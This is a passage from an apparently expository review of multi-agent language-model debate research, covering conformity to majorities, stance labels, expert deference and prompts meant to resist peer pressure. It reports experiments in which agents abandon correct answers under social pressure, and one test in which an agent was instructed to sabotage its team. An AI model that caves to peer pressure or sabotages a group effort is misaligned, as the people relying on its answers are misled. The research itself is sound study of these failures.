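TrueMAD makes many more calls than ordinary debate, and the extra calls could help regardless of their content. Bao and colleagues therefore tested two alternatives with the same number of extra calls. In one, the model wrote general notes on all four answers, and the program gave each agent three of these notes at random. In the other, each agent received three critiques it had written of its own answer. For this test, they report only the accuracy of individual agents, not of the vote.

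| Individual accuracy (percent, ± spread) | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, no extra calls | 29.81 ± 2.49 | 54.12 ± 1.29 | 77.88 ± 0.45 |
| General notes | 31.48 ± 1.05 | 56.40 ± 2.63 | 77.08 ± 1.18 |
| Self-critiques | 33.33 ± 1.00 | 54.55 ± 2.70 | 75.21 ± 1.34 |
| TrueMAD | 35.37 ± 2.36 | 58.00 ± 0.60 | 79.29 ± 0.62 |

TrueMAD scored highest on all three tests, beating general notes by an average of 2.6 points and self-critiques by 3.2. But on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the better of the two alternatives achieved about 60 percent of TrueMAD's gain, so much of the improvement there may come from having more text to reason with. On TruthfulQA, both alternatives did worse than ordinary debate.

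Each method also started from its own first answers, so some of the differences may have existed before the agents received any advice. Bao and colleagues call the test supporting rather than definitive evidence. A stricter test would start every method from the same stored answers, as Hao and colleagues did.

### Corrections and corruptions under advice

Bao and colleagues measured how answers changed by dividing the chance that a wrong agent becomes right by the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. A ratio above 1 means that a wrong agent is more likely to switch than a right one. If the ratio is R, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula gives a break-even accuracy of R/(R + 1), above which further revision does more harm than good.

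| | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, ordinary debate | 0.85 | 1.28 | 4.31 |
| Ratio, TrueMAD | 1.96 | 1.65 | 4.81 |
| Break-even accuracy, ordinary debate | 46% | 56% | 81% |
| Break-even accuracy, TrueMAD | 66% | 62% | 83% |

Ordinary debate still improved accuracy on AIME, despite a ratio below 1, because agents were right only about a quarter of the time, which left many more wrong answers to correct. On GPQA-Diamond, ordinary debate finished at 54 percent, close to its break-even point of 56 percent, which may be why further rounds barely helped. These break-even points assume the ratio is the same in every round and on every question. Bao and colleagues report only the ratio, which could come from many changes in both directions or from very few.

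Most of TrueMAD's benefit came on questions where at most one of the four agents was right at first. On those questions, final individual accuracy was 14.7 percent with TrueMAD and 7.6 percent with ordinary debate on AIME, 17.2 and 9.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and 15.7 and 6.6 percent on TruthfulQA. Where at least three agents were right at first, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other on every test.

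A lone correct agent also won support more often. The chance that more than one agent was right in the next round rose from 25 to 55 percent on AIME and from 25 to 32 percent on GPQA-Diamond. On TruthfulQA it rose from 14 to 25 percent, but the changed prompt alone raised it to 34 percent, so one-to-one messages are not always the best way to help a minority. Even with advice, more than four out of five agents still ended up wrong on questions where the majority started out wrong.

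The content of the discussion improved only modestly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated, from 1 to 10, how precisely each reply identified an error in a peer's argument. TrueMAD raised the average rating from 3.2 to 3.8 on AIME and from 3.8 to 5.4 on TruthfulQA.

### The cost of pairwise messages

Four agents form 12 ordered pairs, so TrueMAD needs 12 extra messages before each revision, or 48 over the four revisions. Ordinary debate takes 20 calls for the same five rounds, so TrueMAD takes 68, or 3.4 times as many. With N agents, TrueMAD needs N(N − 1) extra messages before each revision, which is 90 for ten agents.

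Bao and colleagues don't compare TrueMAD with a vote over 68 separate answers, or with a vote over the four first answers. In several other experiments, voting matched or beat debate with the same amount of computation, so it remains unclear whether advice justifies the computation it uses. Their vote also required a strict majority, so a two-to-two split counted as wrong. A method that makes agents agree more often can therefore score higher without finding any new answers.

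Stopping after two revisions instead of four would halve the number of messages, to 24. Individual accuracy with TrueMAD was 34.2 percent on AIME after two revisions and 35.4 percent after four. On GPQA-Diamond it rose from 56.8 to 58.0 percent, and on TruthfulQA it did not improve further. Agents could also advise only those whose answers differ from their own. In the coat example, this would drop the two messages in which B and C confirm each other's mistake. But it would also drop messages that support a right answer, which Bao and colleagues consider part of the method's purpose. They leave selective advice to future work.

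### Disagreement that changes no answers

An agent may express or receive disagreement without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) measured the two separately. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three GPT-5.6 models, and some of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

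In each turn, an agent wrote a reply to one message from a peer. It then labelled how far it agreed with that message, on a four-level scale, and gave its current answer and its reasons. The peers saw only the reply. Qian varied the tone by adding an instruction to individual turns. In friendly turns, the agent was told to look for common ground and "concede points readily when the other side has merit". In hostile turns, it was told to stress-test every position, including its own, and that premature consensus was a failure. Neutral turns had no added instruction.

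| Replies reporting strong agreement (percent) | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 |
| Two agents, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 |
| Two agents, mixed families | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 |
| Three agents, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 |
| Three agents, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 |
| Three agents, mixed families | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 |

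One instruction was therefore enough to weaken most strong agreement. Copies of the same model mostly moved to "leaning agree". In mixed groups, about four in ten hostile replies were labelled "leaning disagree". "Strongly disagree" appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

Qian examined the debates in five layers, the first being these labels and the second the text of the replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated a sample of the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions, and chose the same level as the agent in 82 to 92 percent of cases. So the agents disagreed in their arguments as well as in their labels.

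In the third layer, the answers themselves, agents in groups of two made changes in only 4 to 5 percent of turns. These changes were concentrated in turns where an agent conceded. When a peer had leaned towards disagreement and the agent then reported strong agreement with that peer, the agent changed its answer in all 35 cases among GPT-5.6 models and in 55 percent of 20 cases in mixed groups. When the agent kept disagreeing, it changed its answer at most 3 percent of the time.

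The fourth layer used the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling assigned to the possible answers. Each model's probability for the answer it already held stayed above 90 percent on average and changed little from turn to turn. Objections had more effect on the reasons than on these probabilities. When two agents kept leaning towards disagreement, Qwen's rating of its own earlier statement fell from 6.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, relative to a neutral filler text of similar length. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

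The last layer compared each agent's first answer with its final one. The two matched in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases, depending on the group.

Qian then privately instructed agents in 300 mixed-group exchanges to oppose the message they had received. In reply, 76 percent of their peers leaned towards disagreement, compared with 26 percent in the natural debates. But the peers changed their own answers in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the forced opposition.

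These results don't contradict TrueMAD's, because survey questions of this kind have no correct answer. Qian therefore can't count corrections, and an agent that keeps its opinion hasn't failed. On a problem such as the coat's price, by contrast, an objection can point to a step that anyone can check. Most replies in the study reported strong agreement even without a tone instruction, so many agents probably started from the same answer and had no reason to move. The prompt also told them not to change their position merely because they had to report it. The study does rule out using the amount of stated disagreement to measure how much a debate is correcting.

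Qian's debates also show why a stance should refer to a specific claim. In the university debate, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the statement, but Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Terra still chose "strongly agree" because the label referred to Inkling's central position, so the label didn't show either objection. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its reasons without changing its answer.

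Recording an agent's first answer, the first step of the procedure, may protect a right agent from the majority but also make a wrong one harder to correct. When Qwen saw only the question, it gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 46 percent, compared with 93 percent once its own first answer was part of the discussion. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer, not to the debate. The program must store the first answer for comparison in any case, but showing it to the agent again is optional.

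### The missing test of the stance label

None of these experiments tests the stance label separately from the critique that comes with it. Chun and Ahmed's tag also controlled when the discussion stopped. The reflect-critique-refine prompt introduced self-criticism, peer criticism and a demand for reasons at once. TrueMAD added advice without requiring a label. Qian's agents always wrote both a reply and a label, and their peers never saw the label. The evidence for stance statements is therefore mostly evidence for targeted critique, and adding "agree" or "disagree" to the critique may have no further effect.

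*From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a suitable design for a larger set of message types. Its agents normally write messages of prescribed types, and in one comparison they go through the same stages in free text. A test of the stance label could work the same way, with four conditions that start from the same stored answers:

- Agents write one-to-one advice in free text.
- They write the same advice but must begin with "agree" or "disagree" and the claim they mean.
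- They send only the label and the claim, without a reason.
- They write the labelled advice, but the program removes the label before the peer reads it.

Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of requiring a label. The last condition shows whether the label affects the agent that writes it or the one that reads it. Writing "disagree" first might keep an agent from softening its objection, or it might make the agent keep defending a mistake. A fifth condition with the label after the reason would help separate these effects.

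Such a test needs more than the 488 questions that Bao and colleagues used, because a one-word label is likely to have a smaller effect than 48 extra messages. Until someone runs it, a designer can still include the label so that the program can record who disagreed with whom, and about what, without interpreting free text.

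## Deciding whether to keep or change an answer

A checkable reason from a peer can justify changing an answer. Agent A's objection about the price of the coat was such a reason, because it named a step that B and C could redo. New evidence can also justify a change, because it gives the agent a fact it lacked when it first answered. The number of peers who disagree is also evidence, but its strength depends on whether they reached their answers independently.

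### What three dissenting peers are worth

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which are equally likely in advance, and that each agent is right 70 percent of the time. One agent answers X, and its three peers all answer Y. If their errors are independent, this can happen in two ways:

- X is right, so the agent is right and all three peers are wrong. The probability is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0189.
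- Y is right, so the agent is wrong and all three peers are right. The probability is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1029.

The chance that X is right is therefore 0.0189 / (0.0189 + 0.1029), or about 16 percent.

Now suppose the three peers are effectively copies of one another and always give the same answer. They then count as one opinion, so the two probabilities become 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7. These are equal, so X has a 50 percent chance of being right.

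Real peers usually fall somewhere between fully independent and copies of one another, and a little doubt about their independence makes a large difference. A 20 percent chance that the three are copies raises X's chance from 16 to 31 percent, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 42 percent.

With more than two options, independent agreement is stronger evidence, because agents that err independently rarely choose the same wrong answer. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, X's chance falls to 2 percent. But Kim and colleagues found that language models often give the same wrong answer, so agreement among models is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

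The agent's own ability also matters. If an agent that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with three independent peers who are each right 70 percent of the time, its answer has only a 41 percent chance of being correct. The agent would have to be right about 93 percent of the time for its answer to be more likely correct than theirs. If the three peers are copies of one another, the 90 percent agent's chance rises to 79 percent.

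### How alike agents become

Even peers that start out independent don't stay that way once they read each other's messages. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much variety a discussion removes. They gave 25 agents different occupations and opinions and had them discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. All the agents in a run used the same small model, one of three with seven or eight billion parameters. A different model rated every reply on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. For comparison, the agents also continued alone from the same first replies, seeing only their own earlier text.

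The agents' opinions became more alike even without contact. On average, the variance of their stances, a measure of spread, fell by 44 percent when they worked alone, by 86 percent when every agent read all the others, and by 70 and 82 percent in two sparser networks. Groups ended with less variance than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 runs.

Each run began with twelve agents assigned to either side and one neutral agent, but in 53 runs, all the agents that still held a stance at the end were on the same side. Agents in groups became more extreme on average, while agents working alone became more moderate.

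These questions have no correct answer, so the convergence wasn't a mistake in itself. A narrower spread of opinions is only indirect evidence that agents would make the same errors. The prompts may explain part of the narrowing among agents working alone, because only the first round asked them to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance. But the further narrowing in groups came from reading peers' answers, and about two thirds of the groups' total narrowing had occurred by round two. An agent that wants to count how many peers agree should count the answers they gave before reading anyone else's, because later agreement partly repeats what the agents have told each other.

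### How agents respond to numbers

Agents often side with the larger group even when nothing indicates that its members are independent. Hao and colleagues tested this with 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had first answered incorrectly, keeping its answer when it reconsidered alone. They made up answers for its four peers, included no reasoning, and varied how many were correct.

| Correct peers out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
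|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy afterwards (percent) | 5.6 | 14.0 | 61.2 | 89.2 |

The agent seldom chose the right answer when only one peer gave it and the other three agreed on a wrong one, but it nearly always did when three peers were correct. The question and the right answer were the same in both cases, so the agent was responding mainly to how many peers backed an answer. That helps when the majority is right, but it also makes the agent likely to follow a wrong majority.

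Agents that start with the right answer and have an ally are much less likely to change it. In another test, three anonymous peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right one. GPT-4o kept its right answer in 95 percent of 14,055 cases, and Qwen3-Plus in 97 percent. Hao and colleagues did not limit this test to disputed questions, so many of the questions were probably easy. In their main experiment, agents that started with the right answer but had no ally usually gave in on disputed questions.

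How a prompt describes other models' agreement can matter more than their arguments. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) used 400 humanities questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer confidently by itself. The model was shown arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Some arguments were persuasive, while others were deliberately weak, almost nonsensical. Some versions of the prompt ended with a line stating that all three models agreed.

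| Llama's wrong answers (percent) | Persuasive arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed perspectives | 35.75 | 10.25 |
| Unnamed, with the closing line | 81.00 | 45.50 |
| Named models, with the closing line | 75.75 | 30.25 |

Llama had just read three arguments for the same answer, so the closing line added no new information. It still more than doubled Llama's errors. Weak arguments with the line misled Llama more often than persuasive arguments without it. Naming the models had no further effect.

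Replacing one of the three with a model that argued for the right answer cut the errors from 75.75 to 5.25 percent. Between 80 and 90 percent of that effect remained when the dissenter stated the right answer without arguing for it. Some effect of this kind is reasonable, because in the two-option example an agent with one ally against two independent opponents has a 50 percent chance of being right, compared with 16 percent when it is alone against three. But Llama's response was closer to a switch than to a gradual weighing of evidence. With four peers, it erred 12.75 percent of the time when three were wrong and 80.25 percent when all four were.

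When Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the three arguments as Llama's own earlier output instead of as text from a user, errors rose to 97.75 percent. With three wrong peers and one right one, the same change raised errors from 12.75 to 60.25 percent. A controlling program should therefore keep peers' messages clearly separate from the agent's own.

The RLHF in the title is training on human ratings, a common explanation for why models give in. But in ten of twelve comparisons across four model families, models without assistant training gave in at least as often as the trained versions. This complicates Du and colleagues' suspicion that training models to be polite makes them agreeable in debates, although their study measured consensus after a debate, while this one measured errors under a single burst of pressure. The main experiment also made Llama name an option immediately, without working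 through the question. An agent that can reason first may resist better if it uses that reasoning to check what it has read.

### Wrong answers with plausible reasons

Asking agents to follow reasons instead of numbers helps only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a correct earlier answer and showing it one peer's wrong answer. The peer either stated its answer, asserted that the answer was correct, added general text that didn't address the question, or gave a plausible but false argument about the question.

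| Agents adopting the wrong answer (percent) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer asserted to be correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer with empty reasoning | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer with plausible false reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

One example of the empty reasoning was that the answer "fits the overall context of the question". Such reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the peer's wrong answer but made DeepSeek less likely to, as if DeepSeek took an empty reason as evidence against the peer. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave a plausible false argument.

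One of those arguments concerned GARCH, a standard model of how the volatility of financial returns changes over time. The peer argued that the basic version captures the tendency of bad news to raise volatility more than good news does, but also mentioned that the model uses past *squared* shocks. A fall of 2 percent and a rise of 2 percent have the same square, so the basic version predicts the same volatility after either. An agent could reject the argument using only what the peer had written, but it had to connect the two statements.

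The percentages are too high to describe ordinary debate because Hao and colleagues chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already tended to give in to peers' reasoning. This selection also makes the comparison with the other two models unfair to GPT-4o. In about half the cases, the correct "earlier answer" wasn't the one GPT-4o had given. The false arguments were also longer than the bare answers. The order of the conditions is more informative than the exact percentages.

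Full debates can show the same weakness. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran groups of three agents using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. The agents answered each question separately and then debated for two rounds. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Compared with the vote before discussion, accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and in seven on MMLU, but rose in six on GSM8K. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but the group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents dropped from 40 to 28 percent on MMLU.

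The task alone doesn't explain these losses, since Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents gained from debate on CommonsenseQA. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one when no peer shared the right answer, and less likely as more peers shared it. They didn't have agents reconsider alone, however, and Hao and colleagues' control suggests that some of the changes would have happened anyway. Questions on which no peer shares an agent's answer may also be harder, making any agent more likely to change its answer.

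Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would score one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, and that their goal was to maximize the score. Corruptions did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose. Telling agents that accuracy will be rewarded does not necessarily help them judge a peer's argument.

Agents have a better chance with logic puzzles, because they can test each argument against the puzzle's statements. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Agents had to work out every player's role. They discussed one player at a time and could revise their answer about that player before moving on.

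| Puzzles solved completely (percent) | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Four players | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Six players | 6.0 | 46.7 |
| Eight players | 3.3 | 36.0 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the debate also gave agents many more calls and let a stronger model break ties. But individual agents also improved, from 35.3 to 77.1 percent on the smallest puzzles, so the tie-breaker can't explain the whole gain.

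Even here, agents rarely corrected a mistake that most of the group shared. When agents began discussing a player in a wrong majority, they ended on the right answer in 3.6 percent of cases with the weakest model and 34.4 percent with the strongest. Agents that began in a correct majority ended on the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues estimated that, of the changes they compared, leaving a wrong majority for the right answer raised final accuracy most, and that it mattered more in larger puzzles. This is partly because one such switch can change the vote in a group of three.

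Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended on the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, while the rate for those that didn't was usually below 55 percent. This suggests that the quality of an argument is a useful guide when a person or program can assess it. But following sound arguments may not have caused the success, because easier puzzles may produce both better arguments and more right answers.

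### Failing to defer

An agent can also be too reluctant to give up its answer, or can give up only part of it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four different models that talked freely for four rounds and then voted. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, including SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (difficult questions from many disciplines). In one condition, the team's prompt named the member with the most expertise on the question.

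| Accuracy (percent) | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| HLE, text only | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The last column is the accuracy a team would reach if it followed a member with the right answer whenever it had one. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert fell short of this standard by 6.3 percent on MMLU-Pro and by 41.1 percent on HLE. The standard is very demanding because it also counts correct guesses. Compared with the best single model, the same teams were at most two points worse on four of the benchmarks but more than ten points worse on MATH-500.

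When the experimenters named the expert, teams did better on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro and beat the best single model on those four. They still fell short of the demanding standard by 4 to 24 percent. The experimenters could name the right expert for each question only because they had the answer key, which a working group doesn't have.

The failure to defer is clearer in exercises that Pappu and colleagues borrowed from research on human teams. In one, the agents imagine a crash landing on the Moon and rank 15 items by how useful they would be. One agent received NASA's expert information about the items. Error was measured as the total distance between a ranking and NASA's. When nobody named the expert, the teams' error was 79 percent higher than the expert's alone. When the prompt named the expert and told the others to defer, it was 82 percent higher. In an exercise about a fire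 at sea, the figures were 56 and 59 percent. The agents in these exercises were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small models from 2024.

The transcripts show how the expert's knowledge got lost. In the Moon exercise, the expert objected to ranking a portable heating unit higher, because the crew was on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise, without giving any reason why eighth place was correct.

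Gemini 3.0 Pro classified the messages in such discussions, and two people checked a sample. In the Moon exercise and in one about choosing a student president, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and when experts conceded more. They did better when non-experts deferred. The fire-at-sea exercise showed the same pattern, but it could be due to chance. These are correlations from ranking tasks, where a middle position always exists. A multiple-choice test has no compromise between options A and C, so the benchmark gaps may have other causes.

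Compromise also limits the damage one bad member can do. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, while the others had no special information. The teams' rankings became only slightly worse.

A simple average shows why both effects can occur together. Suppose an item belongs in second place, but only the expert knows this and three other agents put it tenth. The average is eighth, which loses most of the expert's knowledge. Now suppose the item belongs in third place, and three honest agents put it there while a saboteur puts it fifteenth. The average is sixth, so the honest agents have offset most of the saboteur's error. With seven other agents instead of three, the first average would be ninth and the second between fourth and fifth. Larger teams lost more of the expert's advantage in these exercises. To keep an expert's influence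 without giving a saboteur the same influence, agents need some way to tell them apart, such as a record of past accuracy or a reason they can check.

### A rule for revising

The following rule asks an agent that wants to change its answer what changed its mind.

1. If it was a peer's reason, the agent names the step in its own solution that was wrong and redoes it from the question. It changes its answer only if the new result supports the change.
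2. If it was a new fact, the agent quotes the fact and its source, then answers again using all the facts it has. It doesn't simply take over the peer's conclusion.
3. If it was only the number of peers or how sure they sounded, the agent keeps its answer and reports the disagreement.
4. If it can't say what changed its mind, it keeps its answer.

The third step is reasonable if the group ends with a vote. Agreement among three independent peers is good evidence, but the vote will count them anyway. An agent that joins a majority because of the majority's size adds no information to the group and removes a sign that the question is disputed. Stated confidence also adds little information. In Hao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's average confidence in its first answers was 99.5 out of 100 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong.

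An agent that has to act on its own answer, when no vote will follow, should consider how many peers gave each answer. It should count only first answers and treat copies of one model as little more than one peer. Another exception is when one member has a much better record on similar questions, because a simple vote gives that expert no extra weight. Agents can then adopt the expert's answer, but they should mark the change as deference so that nobody later counts it as separate support.

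No experiment has tested this rule as a whole, and experiments with similar prompts are discouraging. Hao and colleagues told agents to change their first answer only for a concrete reason why it was wrong. Among the fifth of agents most likely to follow their peers, corruptions fell by 1.4 points, but corrections fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had started out right and were at high risk of giving in, the instruction raised accuracy from 42.5 to 57.1 percent. So the prompt made agents keep their answers more often, whether they were right or wrong. However, agents in that experiment saw only their peers' answers, whereas the one-to-one advice in TrueMAD would also give them reasons to check.

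Fadel and colleagues built a stricter version into the program. It removed names, merged near-identical arguments and reminded agents that the number of arguments is not a reason. Each agent answered twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and its stance moved only if both answers moved in the same direction. The groups kept more variety in 84 of 108 runs, but on average this delayed the loss by only about one round, and the variance still fell by half or more in 91 runs. Kumarappan and Mujoo's best defensive prompt cut errors by 65 points against the kind of pressure it was written for, but by only 14 to 28 points against other kinds.

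A designer should therefore rely as little as possible on the agent to restrain itself. The program can store first answers, delete statements that all the agents agree, and reject a changed answer unless the agent names a step or fact to support it. Where possible, the program can also run the check itself, for instance by executing a calculation.

In the two-option example, the agent that answered X faces three peers who answered Y. Under the rule, the agent keeps X if it has seen only their answers. If the peers are independent, X is probably wrong, but keeping it doesn't hurt the group because Y still wins the vote three to one. If the peers are copies, X and Y are equally likely to be right, and switching would make the group look unanimous when the evidence is evenly split.

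Now suppose the peers all give the same reason and the agent checks it. In this invented case, the reason passes 90 percent of the time if Y is right and 30 percent if Y is wrong.

| Chance that X is right (percent) | Three independent peers | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees only their answers | 16 | 50 |
| Their reason passes the check | 6 | 25 |
| Their reason fails the check | 56 | 88 |

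The agent should switch to Y if the reason passes and keep X if it fails, even when the three peers are independent. The agent rarely knows how independent they are, but it doesn't need to know this to follow the rule.

All of this depends on the quality of the check. If the agent shares the misconception behind the peers' reason, the reason will pass the check just as often when Y is wrong as when Y is right, so the chances go back to 16 and 50 percent. Under the rule the agent would still switch to Y, and it would record a reason that looks like independent confirmation. Running a calculation in code or looking up a fact in a source is less likely to repeat the agents' mistake.

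## Instructing or appointing agents to dissent

Agents can check an objection only if somebody raises it. Designers have tried three ways to get more objections out of a group:

- Permission to dissent tells agents to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagrees.
- A resistance instruction tells agents not to change their answer just because the majority has a different one.
- An opposing role requires an agent to object, whatever it thinks.

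In the second run of the concert problem, A and B started with the right answer, 40, but both ended up publicly answering 38. Permission to dissent could have led A to say 40, because A still privately held that answer. It would not have helped B, whose private answer had already changed. An instruction to resist persuasion might have kept B at 40 too. But in the first run, A and B persuaded C and D to give up the wrong answer, 38, and the same instruction might have prevented that. An agent assigned an opposing role would have argued against 38 in the second run, but by the end of the first run it would have been arguing against the correct answer.

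### Right and wrong majorities

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, describe the pull of the majority with a formula. The probability that an agent gives an answer is proportional to

(its probability from the agent's own reasoning) × e^(β × its agreement with the peers' answers)

The prompt influences β, which describes how an agent responds to popular answers. The agent favours them if β is positive, avoids them if β is negative, and relies on its own reasoning if β is zero.

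Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent's own reasoning leads to the right one 60 percent of the time. The table shows how often the agent answers correctly if the majority's support doubles an answer's weight, leaves it unchanged or halves it.

| Effect of majority support | Majority is right | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the weight | 75% | 43% |
| No effect | 60% | 60% |
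| Halves the weight | 43% | 75% |

An agent that resists the majority avoids some errors when the majority is wrong but makes others when it is right. In this example, following the majority beats ignoring it if the majority is right more than about 53 percent of the time. An instruction can avoid this trade-off only by improving the agent's own reasoning, for example by making it check its peers' arguments more carefully. Permission to dissent doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects what an agent tells the others, not what it concludes.

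### Permission to disagree

Mansuri and colleagues ran their discussions under three conditions. The honest instruction began, "State your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else." The neutral condition added no instruction. The cohesion instruction warned agents that contradicting the group would have negative consequences and that they would be evaluated on team cohesion as well as correctness. It told them, "Defer to the group's emerging consensus unless you are certain it is wrong."

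In the hiring task, agents withheld least under the honest instruction and most under the cohesion instruction. Groups given the cohesion instruction were mostly among those that gained least from discussion. The honest instruction went a little beyond permission by also telling agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement, and this encouragement may explain part of the instruction's effect.

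Even the honest instruction left the reasoning models above their critical withholding rates.

### Forcing agents to withhold or to speak

An instruction can change several behaviours at once, so Mansuri and colleagues also controlled withholding directly. They used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the neutral instruction, on the 120 hiring tasks and the 65 HiddenBench tasks. They recorded their predictions in advance and compared three conditions:

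- In the forced-majority condition, the program replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's answer. If the visible answers were tied, the agent's own answer stood.
- In the transparent condition, the program replaced each public answer with the agent's private answer.
- In the control condition, the program left the public answers alone.

Forcing agents to state the majority's answer nearly removed the gain from discussion. Publishing their private answers raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed in the control condition. With the other three models, agents that publicly joined the majority had usually joined it privately too, so replacing their public answers with their private ones usually changed nothing.

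This is consistent with the withholding rates the researchers measured for these models, because those rates also count agents whose private answers have moved to the majority's since the previous round. In the concert example, publishing the private answers would bring back A's 40 but not B's. Telling agents to be honest likewise can only bring out disagreement that still exists.

Permission to dissent also lets mistaken agents speak up against a correct majority. In the withholding model, this does no lasting harm to a nearly unanimous group as long as reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than not. If the net correction rate γ is negative, a wrong minority can grow unless agents hide more than a fraction |γ|/(|γ| + a) of their disagreements, where a is the internalization rate. For example, if γ is −0.2 and a is 0.5, the group stays correct only if agents hide more than about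 29 percent of their disagreements.

The negative net correction on MuSiQue suggests that this case can arise in practice, although the groups there still gained slightly from discussion.

### Instructions to resist the majority

Cui and colleagues wrote a prompt to reduce conformity. It begins with a warning that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers. Each agent must then list its own reasoning, identify specific errors in the others' reasoning, check whether it has made similar mistakes, and say whether it is changing its answer and why. The prompt also includes the rule that "Majority opinion cannot be used as a basis for adoption", and instructs an agent to keep its own conclusion if it can't definitively tell whether the others are right.

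They combined this prompt with a new rule that chooses the group's answer by scoring the answers from every round. To separate the effects of the prompt and the rule, they tested the new prompt and an ordinary debate prompt, each with the scoring rule and with a majority vote. Most groups had four agents running Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two models of very different size.

| Average accuracy (percent) | One revision | Two revisions |
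|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, majority vote | 54.06 | 62.71 |
| Resistance prompt, majority vote | 55.73 | 62.50 |
| Ordinary prompt, scoring rule | 61.41 | 69.17 |
| Resistance prompt, scoring rule | 64.43 | 70.42 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the averages for two revisions leave out two sets of competition math problems. Within each column, most of the improvement comes from the scoring rule. With a vote, the resistance prompt added 1.7 points after one revision and nothing after two. With the scoring rule, it added 3.0 points after one revision and 1.3 after two.

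The average after two revisions combines gains and losses. With a vote, the resistance prompt gained six questions out of 80 on one set of arithmetic problems with very large numbers, but lost four out of 80 on MATH500 and another four on a cryptography test. Differences this small could be due to chance, but Cui and colleagues also report that, with this prompt, weaker models failed to switch to correct reasoning on MATH500. They recommend choosing between the two prompts based on the task.

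One of their printed transcripts gives an example of such rigidity. In the problem, Raymond was born 158,360 years before Samantha and had a son at the age of 248,911. Samantha is now 343,769, and the agents have to work out how many years ago the son was born. Raymond is now 502,129, so the answer is 253,218. Under the resistance prompt, an agent subtracted 248,911 from Samantha's age and got 94,858. It described a peer as doing the same subtraction and then adding 158,360, which gives the right answer. The agent had been instructed to name a specific error, and it wrongly named that addition as one and kept 94,858. An agent in the ordinary debate also got the problem wrong, by adopting a peer's answer of 248,911.

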